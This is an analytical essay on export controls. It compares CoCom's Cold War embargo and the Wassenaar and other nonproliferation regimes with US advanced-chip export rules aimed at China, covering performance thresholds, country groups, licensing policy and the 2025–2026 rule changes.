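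US officials often favoured economic warfare, which cost their country little because American firms sold little to the Soviet bloc. US exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952. European governments accepted a broad embargo during the Korean War, and the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952. The Europeans then pressed for a shorter list, and by July 1958 it had 118 items. From then on, CoCom mostly kept to a strategic embargo.

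General-purpose technology makes this distinction hard to maintain. In 1976 a Pentagon panel argued in the Bucy Report that officials should control the know-how for designing and making products more than the products themselves. The panel also wanted to control computers in ordinary commercial use, because these would increase the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. If an office computer has military value for that reason, a strategic embargo on computers is hard to distinguish from economic warfare, and AI chips raise the same difficulty.

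US officials also used export controls to punish Soviet conduct. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, they persuaded the allies to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. After Poland imposed martial law, they proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the list. The National Academies panel advised keeping such punishments out of CoCom. The members agreed that Soviet military power was dangerous, but disputes over punishment put their cooperation on military goods at risk.

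### Whether CoCom held the Soviet Union back

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a US lead of about two to five years. He was judging a programme he had run, yet he credited the controls with only part of that lead. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

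Other officials stressed how much the Soviet Union had obtained. The CIA reported in 1982 that weak enforcement had helped the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. John McMahon, the agency's deputy director, said that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. That is evidence of large-scale evasion, but it does not show that the controls were useless, because a government has less need of spies for things it can buy.

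The Pentagon used documents from a source inside the KGB to calculate that the US lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. To close the gap by six years in a decade, Soviet industry would have had to cover 16 years of American progress in that time. The Pentagon's starting figure is also at least twice Mountain's 1978 estimate. Microelectronics is only one part of electronics, which may explain some of the difference, but estimates this far apart are weak evidence of what the controls achieved.

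The best-known violation came to light in 1987, when US intelligence analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had unusually advanced propellers. Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers, and NATO could no longer track the submarines that had them.

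Toshiba at first turned the Soviet buyers away, but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar machines. The French government defended that sale partly by arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits. Approved sales could do harm too. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, and the sale probably helped improve Soviet missile guidance.

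Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to keep the country behind. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and introducing a new technique could make them miss one. Hanson found that the Soviet chemical industry imported Western equipment and then remained dependent on foreign suppliers. The chemical plants failed to build on what they bought even with the suppliers' help, which does not come with stolen technology. The Soviet Union would probably have lagged in electronics even without CoCom, though perhaps not by as much.

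The National Academies panel called CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" in 1987, after its members had updated the control lists and tightened enforcement. The evidence supports a verdict like that, but it cannot show how many years of delay CoCom caused.

### What the comparison with China shows

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for the controls on China. Controls that start out narrow tend to expand, which weakens enforcement and encourages suppliers to defect. The target obtains much of the technology anyway. Controls also cause quarrels among allies, even when the allies fear the same enemy. Lind and Mastanduno expect all three problems to be worse with China.

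The lesson about expansion fits US policy better than it fits CoCom. In 2023 and 2024 the United States extended its chip rules to more countries, more chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory. CoCom's embargo list was about half as long in 1976 as in 1952, and a CIA cable describes the trend up to 1979 as gradual liberalisation. The number of items is a rough measure, because one entry can cover a whole class of machines. CoCom's members also added robotics and chipmaking equipment in the 1980s. But between crises, allies who wanted to trade with the East resisted US proposals and bargained the list down. The United States can expand its own chip rules without its allies' consent, so these controls may grow faster than CoCom's did.

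Lind and Mastanduno's strongest point is that China absorbs technology much better than the Soviet Union did. Chinese companies face foreign competition and have come to dominate world markets in solar cells and batteries. When the chipmaker SMIC could not buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, it used older ones to make chips not far behind TSMC's, though a much smaller share of them worked.

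Chinese developers also link large numbers of weaker chips together. One expert quoted in the study estimates that a Chinese firm could need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version with reduced performance, to match 1,000 H100s. With equal numbers of chips, the Chinese firm would have a third of the computing power of a firm using H100s. If computing power quadruples every year, the Chinese firm would be about nine and a half months behind.

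The study's evidence of smuggling needs more careful treatment because an AI developer needs chips in bulk, whereas Soviet engineers could learn from a single stolen machine. Journalists have reported that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China during the second Trump administration, but Chinese firms had openly ordered more than $5 billion worth for 2023 and 2024. Smuggling on this scale helps individual buyers, but it does not show that China can get as many chips as it wants. The study also cites DeepSeek as a sign that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation, but nobody knows what the company would have built with more chips.

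Allies' trade with China makes cooperation on export controls harder than it was under CoCom. The Warsaw Pact countries accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals, as it has done against the United States. The allies see less reason to take these risks because most of them feel less threatened by China than they did by the Soviet Union.

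The study gives too little weight to an advantage the United States has today. Because advanced chips depend on so few suppliers, such as ASML and TSMC, it needs fewer governments to cooperate than it did for CoCom's whole industrial list, even if each is more reluctant. In 1979, by contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment found that allied officials generally believed no Western country had a monopoly on any technology. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland could supply some of the items on CoCom's lists.

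### Why CoCom ended and what Wassenaar lacks

The members began adapting CoCom to the end of the Cold War before the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1991 the White House (1991) announced that all 17 had agreed on a new system of controls for dual-use goods with significant military applications. After the collapse later that year, many US allies came to see CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. The United States was ambivalent about keeping it, and CoCom ceased operations on 31 March 1994. Russia still had a large nuclear arsenal, but Western European governments no longer felt directly threatened and had little reason to keep giving up trade.

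The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996, without CoCom's no-undercut rule or its named targets. According to Casey, it also lacks the veto that CoCom members had over one another's most sensitive exports. A single member can still block a new control but can no longer block a sale. Russia, once CoCom's main target, is one of the members that can block new controls.

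## Regimes that say they target no state

CoCom's former members and their new partners gave up naming an enemy when they founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), its controls do not target any country or bloc, and they are not meant to hinder genuine civil trade or limit a state's right to acquire legitimate means of self-defence.

The members' stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use goods. The founding text does not define the phrase or set a quantity. In Senate testimony published by the USIS Washington File as *State Dept.'s Holum on Multilateral Export Controls* (2000), John Holum, the State Department's senior adviser for arms control, said that Iraq's arms build-up before the Gulf War had shown the need for a global regime.

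Whether a build-up is destabilising depends on the buyer's neighbours as well as the buyer. Members can therefore call a build-up in any country destabilising, but they can also disagree about whether it is. The term suits tanks better than chips, because a delivery of tanks strengthens an army at once, whereas a government worried about chips has to argue that computing power will lead to military strength some years later.

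The text also allows members to act together against a state because of what it does, though they may not begin with a list of adversaries, as CoCom did. Members agree to cooperate in keeping arms and sensitive dual-use items from military users if "the behaviour of a state is, or becomes, a cause for serious concern".

### How the other three texts differ

Only Wassenaar's members promise outright not to target any state. The other regimes' guidelines conditionally protect a kind of trade. The table compares Wassenaar's promise with those in the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023).

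| Regime | What the controls are not meant to impede | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Civil transactions | They are genuine |
| MTCR | National space programmes and cooperation in them | They could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological trade and cooperation | It could not contribute to chemical or biological weapons or terrorism |
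| NSG (dual-use items) | International cooperation | It will not contribute to a nuclear explosive, nuclear work outside inspection or nuclear terrorism |

The MTCR's condition rules out most of what the regime promises. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, so almost any launcher programme "could" contribute to a missile. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) points out that the regime has no general exception for space programmes, only limited technical ones for specific items. The NSG's "will not" is easier to satisfy, because a supplier can approve a sale once it is confident of the buyer's intentions.

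The Australia Group's condition is as strict as the MTCR's, but its rule for refusing a sale is narrower. The rule applies when there is suspected use in weapons or terrorism, or a significant risk of diversion.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the oldest of the four regimes, has separate rules for specifically nuclear items, and these rules openly treat states unequally. Its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) apply mainly to sales to "non-nuclear-weapon" states, a legal class that includes every country except the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. A buyer in this class must accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections and accounting, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five recognised powers, including China, are exempt from this requirement.

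### How one list gives unequal results

A country-neutral list requires a licence for every destination. The MTCR guidelines do not distinguish between exports to members and exports to non-members. A Japanese firm that wants to send a listed guidance set to Australia therefore has to apply for a licence, just as it would for Pakistan. Officials treat destinations differently only when they decide each application.

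Under the NSG's dual-use guidelines, officials consider whether the buyer's country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whether it has nuclear plants outside inspection, and whether its government's "actions, statements, and policies" support nonproliferation. They also consider whether the item suits its stated use, and whether the buyer has procured goods secretly or diverted earlier purchases. Two factories can order the same machine tool and get opposite answers because of their own records or their governments'. Officials have to use judgement when they assess a government's support for nonproliferation, and they may judge a friendly government more leniently.

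The regimes' guidelines openly allow members to favour some states over others. Australia Group members may speed up licensing for destinations that they consider to have consistently excellent nonproliferation credentials, and each government decides which destinations qualify. Wassenaar members report licence refusals to one another only when the buyer is in a state outside the arrangement.

National rules can apply a neutral list differently to different countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Missile Technology FAQs* describe US restrictions on missile projects in a named set of countries, Country Group D:4. For rockets and drones that deliver weapons of mass destruction, the restrictions apply worldwide, except to the nuclear forces of NATO's recognised nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France. They therefore cover a part for a Chinese nuclear missile but not the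 same part for a British one.

US officials have treated the MTCR's promise about space in a similar way. *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a US government memo, reports that the memo repeats the promise and then offers "select and vetted" partners case-by-case consideration for the most sensitive space-launch technology. The regime's guidelines extend the promise to every country with a peaceful space programme, but under the memo the benefit goes to countries that Washington has chosen.

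### The unnamed countries of concern

Wassenaar's members broadly agreed on which countries they meant to restrict but did not name them in the founding text. In a March 2000 fact sheet, which Ford quotes, the State Department reported "broad agreement" that the countries of concern were Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Holum gave the Senate the same four names three weeks later, immediately after saying that no country was an explicit target.

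An unwritten list is practical because members can change it without negotiating a new text. Two of the four names were out of date within a few years. In 2003 a US-led invasion overthrew Iraq's government, and Libya renounced its weapons programmes.

All four countries were much weaker than the states restricting them. Ford argues that governments designed Wassenaar for such "rogue" states on the assumption that great-power rivalry was over. On this account, neutrality caused the members few problems in the 1990s, because they agreed about which countries worried them most, and none of those countries was a large market or a member with a vote.

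Holum also said that countries which had contributed to proliferation, such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, were becoming part of the solution. All three joined the MTCR between 1993 and 1995, and an Argentine ambassador chaired the NSG in 2025–2026.

### India's passage from target to member

India is a harder case because it joined three of the regimes while keeping its nuclear weapons. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, met in London and formed what became the NSG. The group's official history still does not name India and refers only to a test by "a non-nuclear-weapon State" (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

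In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear activities a condition of supply. India refused this condition because it kept its weapons programme outside inspection, so it could buy very little from NSG members. The members reaffirmed their guidelines after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

India long regarded the regimes as a way of denying it technology. SIPRI says this concern made it sceptical of them at first. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, records that outsiders criticised the NSG as a cartel or a club. The NSG responded partly by replacing "membership" with "participation" when it describes itself publicly.

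Policy towards India began to change with a joint statement by the United States and India in July 2005. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception that let its members sell listed nuclear items to India's civil programme under safeguards. It based the exception on Indian commitments that included following the group's guidelines, continuing a moratorium on nuclear tests and working towards a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. India did not have to disarm or join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

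Two years later Washington promised to support India's membership of all four regimes. Biswas, an analyst who has written for the Observer Research Foundation, quotes the US pledge to "encourage the evolution of regime membership criteria", which means that the criteria would be adjusted to suit India while India worked to meet them. India joined the MTCR, Wassenaar and the Australia Group between 2016 and 2018.

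The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements*, its 1996 founding text, list adherence to the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the factors for judging an applicant. The members could admit India anyway, though it has not joined the treaty, because these factors are not strict requirements. The same issue has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Ford describes as stalemated over the question.

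India's case shows that a state can leave the restricted group, but it is less clear why India was able to. India tightened its export controls and put its civil reactors under inspection, but it had also become more valuable to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016) noted that some governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) wanted India to join for reasons unrelated to nuclear trade controls, and that the 2008 exception had left the NSG's nonproliferation mission unclear.

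Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, received no such exception, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the NSG has turned down its bids too. Either favouritism towards India or Pakistan's far worse export record could explain the difference, since the network of Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. South Africa is a better example of a reward for conduct, because it dismantled its bombs before it joined the MTCR, although by then it had also replaced its apartheid government.

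### Whether China has a similar route

China once had a chance to join the regimes, which depended largely on what it exported. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017), China agreed in 1992 to follow the MTCR's rules without being a member. Ford says China repeatedly made and broke this promise, after winning relief from US missile sanctions at least twice. Its later applications to three regimes stalled over the same kind of exports.

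In Ford's account, Wassenaar's members kept China out in the 1990s because of its exports and its human rights abuses, and did not yet see it as a serious competitor. Wassenaar's founding text does not list human rights among the factors for admission. The list is open-ended, so members could take them into account, but a government that applied believing that only its arms and export policies mattered would have been misled.

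In June 2026 SIPRI suggested that the members review China's pending applications, hoping to bring China's export controls closer to the agreed lists. It called this "highly challenging in the current international context". Better conduct may no longer be enough for China to gain membership, because members would also have to set aside a rivalry that has grown since China applied.

Membership in the regimes would not entitle China to buy chips. The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have affirmed that membership gives no right to another member's technology. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and is still subject to US chip restrictions.

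China could try to show that the chips it buys would stay in civilian use. One obstacle is Military-Civil Fusion, a Chinese government strategy that Ford describes as an attempt to erase the boundary between the civilian economy and the defence industry. If any company may pass technology to the army, a company's assurance is worth little, and Ford concludes that controls should increasingly cover the whole country. This is still an objection to China's conduct, because China could in principle abandon the strategy and admit inspectors, though they would struggle to verify what a general-purpose chip had computed.

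No such change would satisfy Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, which even a purely civilian Chinese AI industry would narrow.

Russia is the nearest precedent for a great power leaving the group of restricted states. CoCom's main target was the Soviet Union, but Russia became a founding member of Wassenaar. Ford says Russia overcame American reluctance by agreeing not to sell Iran equipment for extracting plutonium. Russia did change its conduct, but it did so after the Soviet collapse, when it was no longer a peer competitor, and China is unlikely to choose that route.

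### Neutrality as a fiction or a constraint

Critics of the regimes can read all this as proof that the claim of neutrality hides Western preferences. Officials knew which countries they meant, favoured chosen partners and made room for India when it became useful. They could also loosen a rule that hindered their own sales. In 2020, after the MTCR's members had failed to agree on a reform, the United States adopted a more permissive interpretation of the limits on drones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in its *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020), is sceptical of one official reason for the change, the need to keep up with growing demand.

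If neutrality really constrains these regimes, refusals should depend on the buyer's conduct and the end use. The NSG says they do, reporting that its members have refused listed items to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Many governments hostile to the West belong to the treaty, so a policy of simply punishing opponents would have led to more refusals to treaty parties. But the NSG gives no figures, and, as under CoCom, firms that expect a refusal may never apply. Outsiders cannot check the record of Wassenaar's members because they keep their exchanges confidential.

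Ford's frustration is more persuasive evidence that the commitment to neutrality constrains the regimes, because he would like them to act against Russia and China. He complains that they cannot formally name even the small countries of concern, let alone apply broad controls to great powers. Russia's ability to block decisions explains part of the difficulty, but the neutrality commitment also gives friendly governments a principled reason to decline such measures.

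The commitment not to target any state applies to what members do jointly, and each may go further alone. The Australia Group's guidelines let a government restrict exports for other reasons of public policy, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines let suppliers add their own conditions. The United States breaks no Wassenaar rule when it blocks chip exports to China, but it cannot present holding China back as Wassenaar's policy without contradicting the founding text. By 2015, members had amended that text's statement of purposes only once, in 2001, to add terrorism.

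Wassenaar members may find it harder to get around their promise not to impede genuine civil transactions than their promise not to target any state. They could add advanced chips to the control list for every destination without naming China. But if they then agreed to refuse all Chinese orders, they would block genuine civil purchases by online shops and hospitals.

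## How US chip rules decide who is restricted

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China on its own, as the regimes allow each member to do. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added four entries to the US control list, covering high-performance chips and related machines and software. No regime had agreed to these entries, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

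Officials have revised the rules repeatedly since then. The table sorts the main parts by the kind of control each one resembles.

| Part of the rules | What it does | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Sets how powerful a chip must be to need a licence | Both |
| Country scope | Sets which destinations and parent companies trigger the licence requirement | Mainly strategic denial |
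| End-use rule for chip factories | Covers even unlisted goods if they are for making advanced chips in China | Nonproliferation method used for strategic denial |
| Restrictions on US persons | Requires Americans to get a licence before helping such factories | Nonproliferation power used for strategic denial |
| Foreign direct product rule | Extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology | Mainly strategic denial |
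| Licensing policy | Tells officials how readily to approve applications | Both |

### The official reasons in 2022

*The United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, lists the Bureau's three reasons for the October 2022 rule. Advanced chips and supercomputers could help China design and test weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons. They could make its military planning, logistics and decision-making faster and more accurate. They could help the Chinese government track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

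Only the concern about weapons of mass destruction belongs to nonproliferation, though only loosely. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so denying it chips cannot keep down the number of nuclear states. It might slow improvements to China's existing arsenal, which is a serious aim because a state that no longer carries out nuclear tests relies on computer simulation to check new designs. But slowing those improvements would limit a rival's strength rather than the spread of nuclear weapons.

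The military reason is the narrower form of strategic denial, close to what CoCom's members called a strategic embargo. The human rights reason fits neither purpose. It would justify refusing chips to surveillance agencies and their suppliers, but not to a Chinese weather bureau or car maker.

These reasons do not include the aim Sullivan had stated a few weeks earlier, the largest possible lead. The journal's note nevertheless attributes the rule to two interests, keeping the US technological advantage and preventing adversaries from equalling it. Later rules state the aim of staying ahead more openly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule that made some sales to China easier, refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority".

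### How powerful a chip must be

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the original rule a year later, rates chips by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits

The formula contains a 2 because each step combines two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chips usually process short numbers faster than long ones, so the formula also multiplies by the length in bits to make speeds at different lengths comparable. If the results still differ, the rule uses the highest. Nvidia's H200, for example, can do about 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It does twice as many steps per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same rating.

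A company could try to escape a limit on TPP by selling several small chips instead of one large one. The rule therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip needs a licence for restricted destinations if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
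| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Below a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, the rule covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. Exporters of chips in the lower group can sometimes use an exception after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security. The H200 is far above the upper group's threshold.

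The Bureau added the density measure in response to how Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 rule. Under that rule, a chip needed a licence only if it was powerful and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the H800, which kept most of the computing power. CSIS quotes the Bureau's finding that such chips gave Chinese customers "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. After the Bureau dropped the condition about links in 2023, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2.

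Nonproliferation rules commonly use numerical thresholds that name no country. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) based its 500 kg threshold on the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, whereas the chip rules' threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP) does not mark the point at which any weapon becomes possible. It is slightly below the rating of Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2020, so it is defined relative to the commercial frontier. The threshold has not changed as chips have improved, and a growing share of new data-centre chips exceeds it. Under the old sliding scale that Sullivan rejected, officials would have raised it.

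### From a chip factory to a weapon

China could also get advanced chips by making them. The October 2022 rule therefore required a licence for goods that otherwise needed none if they were for producing advanced chips in China. The rule at first defined these chips as processors at or below 16 nanometres, working memory at or below 18 nanometres and storage memory with at least 128 layers. The nanometre figures are labels for manufacturing generations, and a lower number means a newer one. The Bureau changed the definitions in December 2024 and again a month later.

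The rule uses the catch-all method that the NSG and the MTCR apply to unlisted goods. Earlier US end-use controls all required a link to a weapon or an army, but this one applies even to a factory that makes only phone processors. CSIS calls the rule a major change of policy, saying that US end-use restrictions had previously applied only to weapons of mass destruction. That slightly overstates the change, since the United States had restricted some goods for military use in China since 2007.

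The restrictions on US persons, a term that covers American companies as well as individuals, required a bolder use of the Bureau's powers. An American engineer who repairs a Japanese machine in Shanghai exports nothing from the United States. US law let the Bureau control such work even when no American goods were involved, but this power traditionally applied to people who helped others develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 the Bureau informed all US persons that they needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China because, it said, this work "could involve" support for such weapons.

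The Bureau's reasoning is that an engineer keeps a machine running, the machine helps make advanced chips, the chips go into a supercomputer, and a weapons laboratory uses the supercomputer to simulate a warhead. Each step is possible, and because the Bureau used the word "could", it did not have to show that any of them had happened. The same reasoning would cover an electrician who wired the factory.

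The reading has a practical defence, which is that nobody can follow a chip once it leaves the factory, so the factory is the last place where a foreign government can exert much control. Nuclear suppliers reason similarly about enrichment plants, which they restrict even when the operator wants only fuel for power stations. But inspectors can measure what an enrichment plant produces, and a state that accepts inspections can become an acceptable customer. The chip rule gives a factory's owner no similar way to qualify. It uses a nonproliferation law for strategic denial, by turning a power to catch the occasional person who helps a weapons programme into a restriction on working in a Chinese industry.

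### Goods made outside the United States

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a rule confined to American territory would not cover most of them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they are made with equipment that is.

In December 2024, the United States extended this rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any US-origin circuitry. The definition of such circuitry includes circuits made with American machines, so CSIS concludes that it covers practically every chip in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the new provisions were meant "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in certain destinations.

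Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over a foreign supplier's sale whether or not the supplier's government agrees. The nonproliferation regimes have no equivalent, since they leave licensing to each supplier's government. A government could use such a rule against a small state's missile programme, so it is not inherently a tool of strategic denial. But it is most useful to a country whose partners do not fully share its aim, as the United States found in the 1980s pipeline dispute.

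### Restricting a whole country

The US rules sort destinations into lettered groups, and exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to three of them. Group D:1 lists countries the United States restricts for national security reasons, D:4 lists countries of missile concern, and D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. The rules are strictest for D:5 and Macau.

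The chip rules use country groups drawn from nonproliferation, but a country's record on weapons does not alone determine whether it faces chip restrictions. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed the United Arab Emirates from the missile group and the group for chemical and biological weapons, citing the country's commitment to effective export controls. The bureau still required a licence to export advanced chips there, with some exceptions.

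The rules also cover the foreign subsidiaries of companies from restricted countries. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that this requirement still applied, although the bureau was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the requirement applies even if the buyer is in Singapore or Malaysia. Exporters therefore have to find out who owns a buyer, and they need a licence even if a covered buyer has a clean record.

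The main argument for such a wide scope rests on Military-Civil Fusion. If any Chinese company might pass technology to the army, denying chips only to the army and its known contractors achieves little.

Critics doubt that the strategy works as well as this argument assumes. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security that American discussion often treated the strategy as accomplished when much of it was still an aspiration. Beijing could also use the same argument to treat every American technology firm as part of the Pentagon, because the US armed forces buy AI from commercial companies too.

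US exemptions also complicate the argument that the risk of military diversion justifies restricting all of China. The January 2026 rule allows some sales to China if the exporter certifies, among other things, that controls on military users do not prohibit them. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres exempts the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says do not pose the same threat. If no Chinese company's assurances can be trusted, these exemptions make little sense, because a retailer could reassign its chips as easily as any other company. But if officials can distinguish retailers from weapons laboratories, the risk of diversion alone does not justify restricting the whole country. The exemption for retailers is easier to explain as strategic denial, since better shopping recommendations do little to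 narrow the American lead in frontier AI.

### One chip, four destinations

To see how these parts combine, suppose that buyers in Iran, China, Malaysia and the Netherlands each order the same H200-class chips in December 2026.

| Destination | Buyer is a local company | Buyer is the subsidiary of a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
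| China | Licence, case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January conditions | The same |
| Malaysia | Licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Netherlands | No licence for ordinary use | Licence, presumption of denial |

Iran gets the harshest treatment, and the general US trade embargo would probably block a chip order even without the chip rules. The January rule moved only China and Macau to case-by-case review and left other arms-embargoed destinations under the presumption of denial. On paper, China, a peer competitor, now has better prospects of buying an H200 than a much weaker state does. A policy meant only to hold China back would do the reverse.

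The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a new licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia on 19 November 2026, when it added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the restricted destinations. The stated concern is that someone will divert the chips, not that Malaysia will misuse them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction, so an American cloud company in Johor can receive the chips without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor there cannot.

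Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This position is awkward because those other investors are the ones who need the licence. Anwar has since told two ministers to find out how the restrictions affect Malaysia's semiconductor industry, according to CNA's *Malaysia PM Anwar chooses ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

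The Dutch buyer needs no licence for its own work but may need one because of its customers. Under the November rule, an exporter must apply if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres operating as a linked network count together. At 15,800 TPP per chip, a Dutch company could rent out about 760 H200s to Chinese customers before reaching the limit. It would also need a licence if it bought the chips for other customers and later used them for Chinese ones.

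The table contains one apparent contradiction. A Chinese company ordering H200s for Shenzhen can get a case-by-case review, but the same order for its subsidiary in Amsterdam faces a presumption of denial. The January concession covers only chips exported from the United States, where an independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment. The exporter must also report volumes and identify remote users. Officials may prefer sales they can count, even if the chips end up in China.

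### From the H20 deal to the November rule

US policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below the published thresholds. It relented in July. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in China, in return for licences.

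Giving the US government a share of H20 sales serves neither nonproliferation nor strategic denial. If an H20 would help China build a dangerous weapon or catch up in AI, it would help just as much after the government takes its share. The deal also raised legal doubts, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications.

The administration also defended the sales on strategic grounds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that China should get enough American chips for its developers to become dependent on American technology. On this view, a total ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, while selling somewhat outdated chips preserves the US lead for longer. Supporters of a ban also want to keep China behind, but by withholding chips. Lutnick's argument is hard to test because China can buy American chips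 while developing its own.

The January 2026 rule applied similar reasoning to much stronger chips. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second that were on sale in the United States when the Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule. It lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limits to fit existing products. Nvidia's next generation of chips is well above those limits.

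Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any US order or use factory capacity needed for American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount that US customers have received. The Bureau says the conditions are meant to keep the destination's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

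A nonproliferation control would not need that condition, which concerns relative strength. An item that makes a weapon possible does not become acceptable to export because the supplier has twice as many. For strategic denial, the ratio matters a great deal. If two countries had only H200s, one had half as many as the other, and computing power quadrupled every year, the follower would be six months behind. The real gap should be wider because American companies can also buy newer chips, although Chinese companies can add domestic ones. The rule is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned, with a cap on quantity added.

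Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In November it said it had stopped shipping them, and it left further licensed sales out of its forecast. The published licensing policy is therefore a poor predictor of how many chips China will receive.

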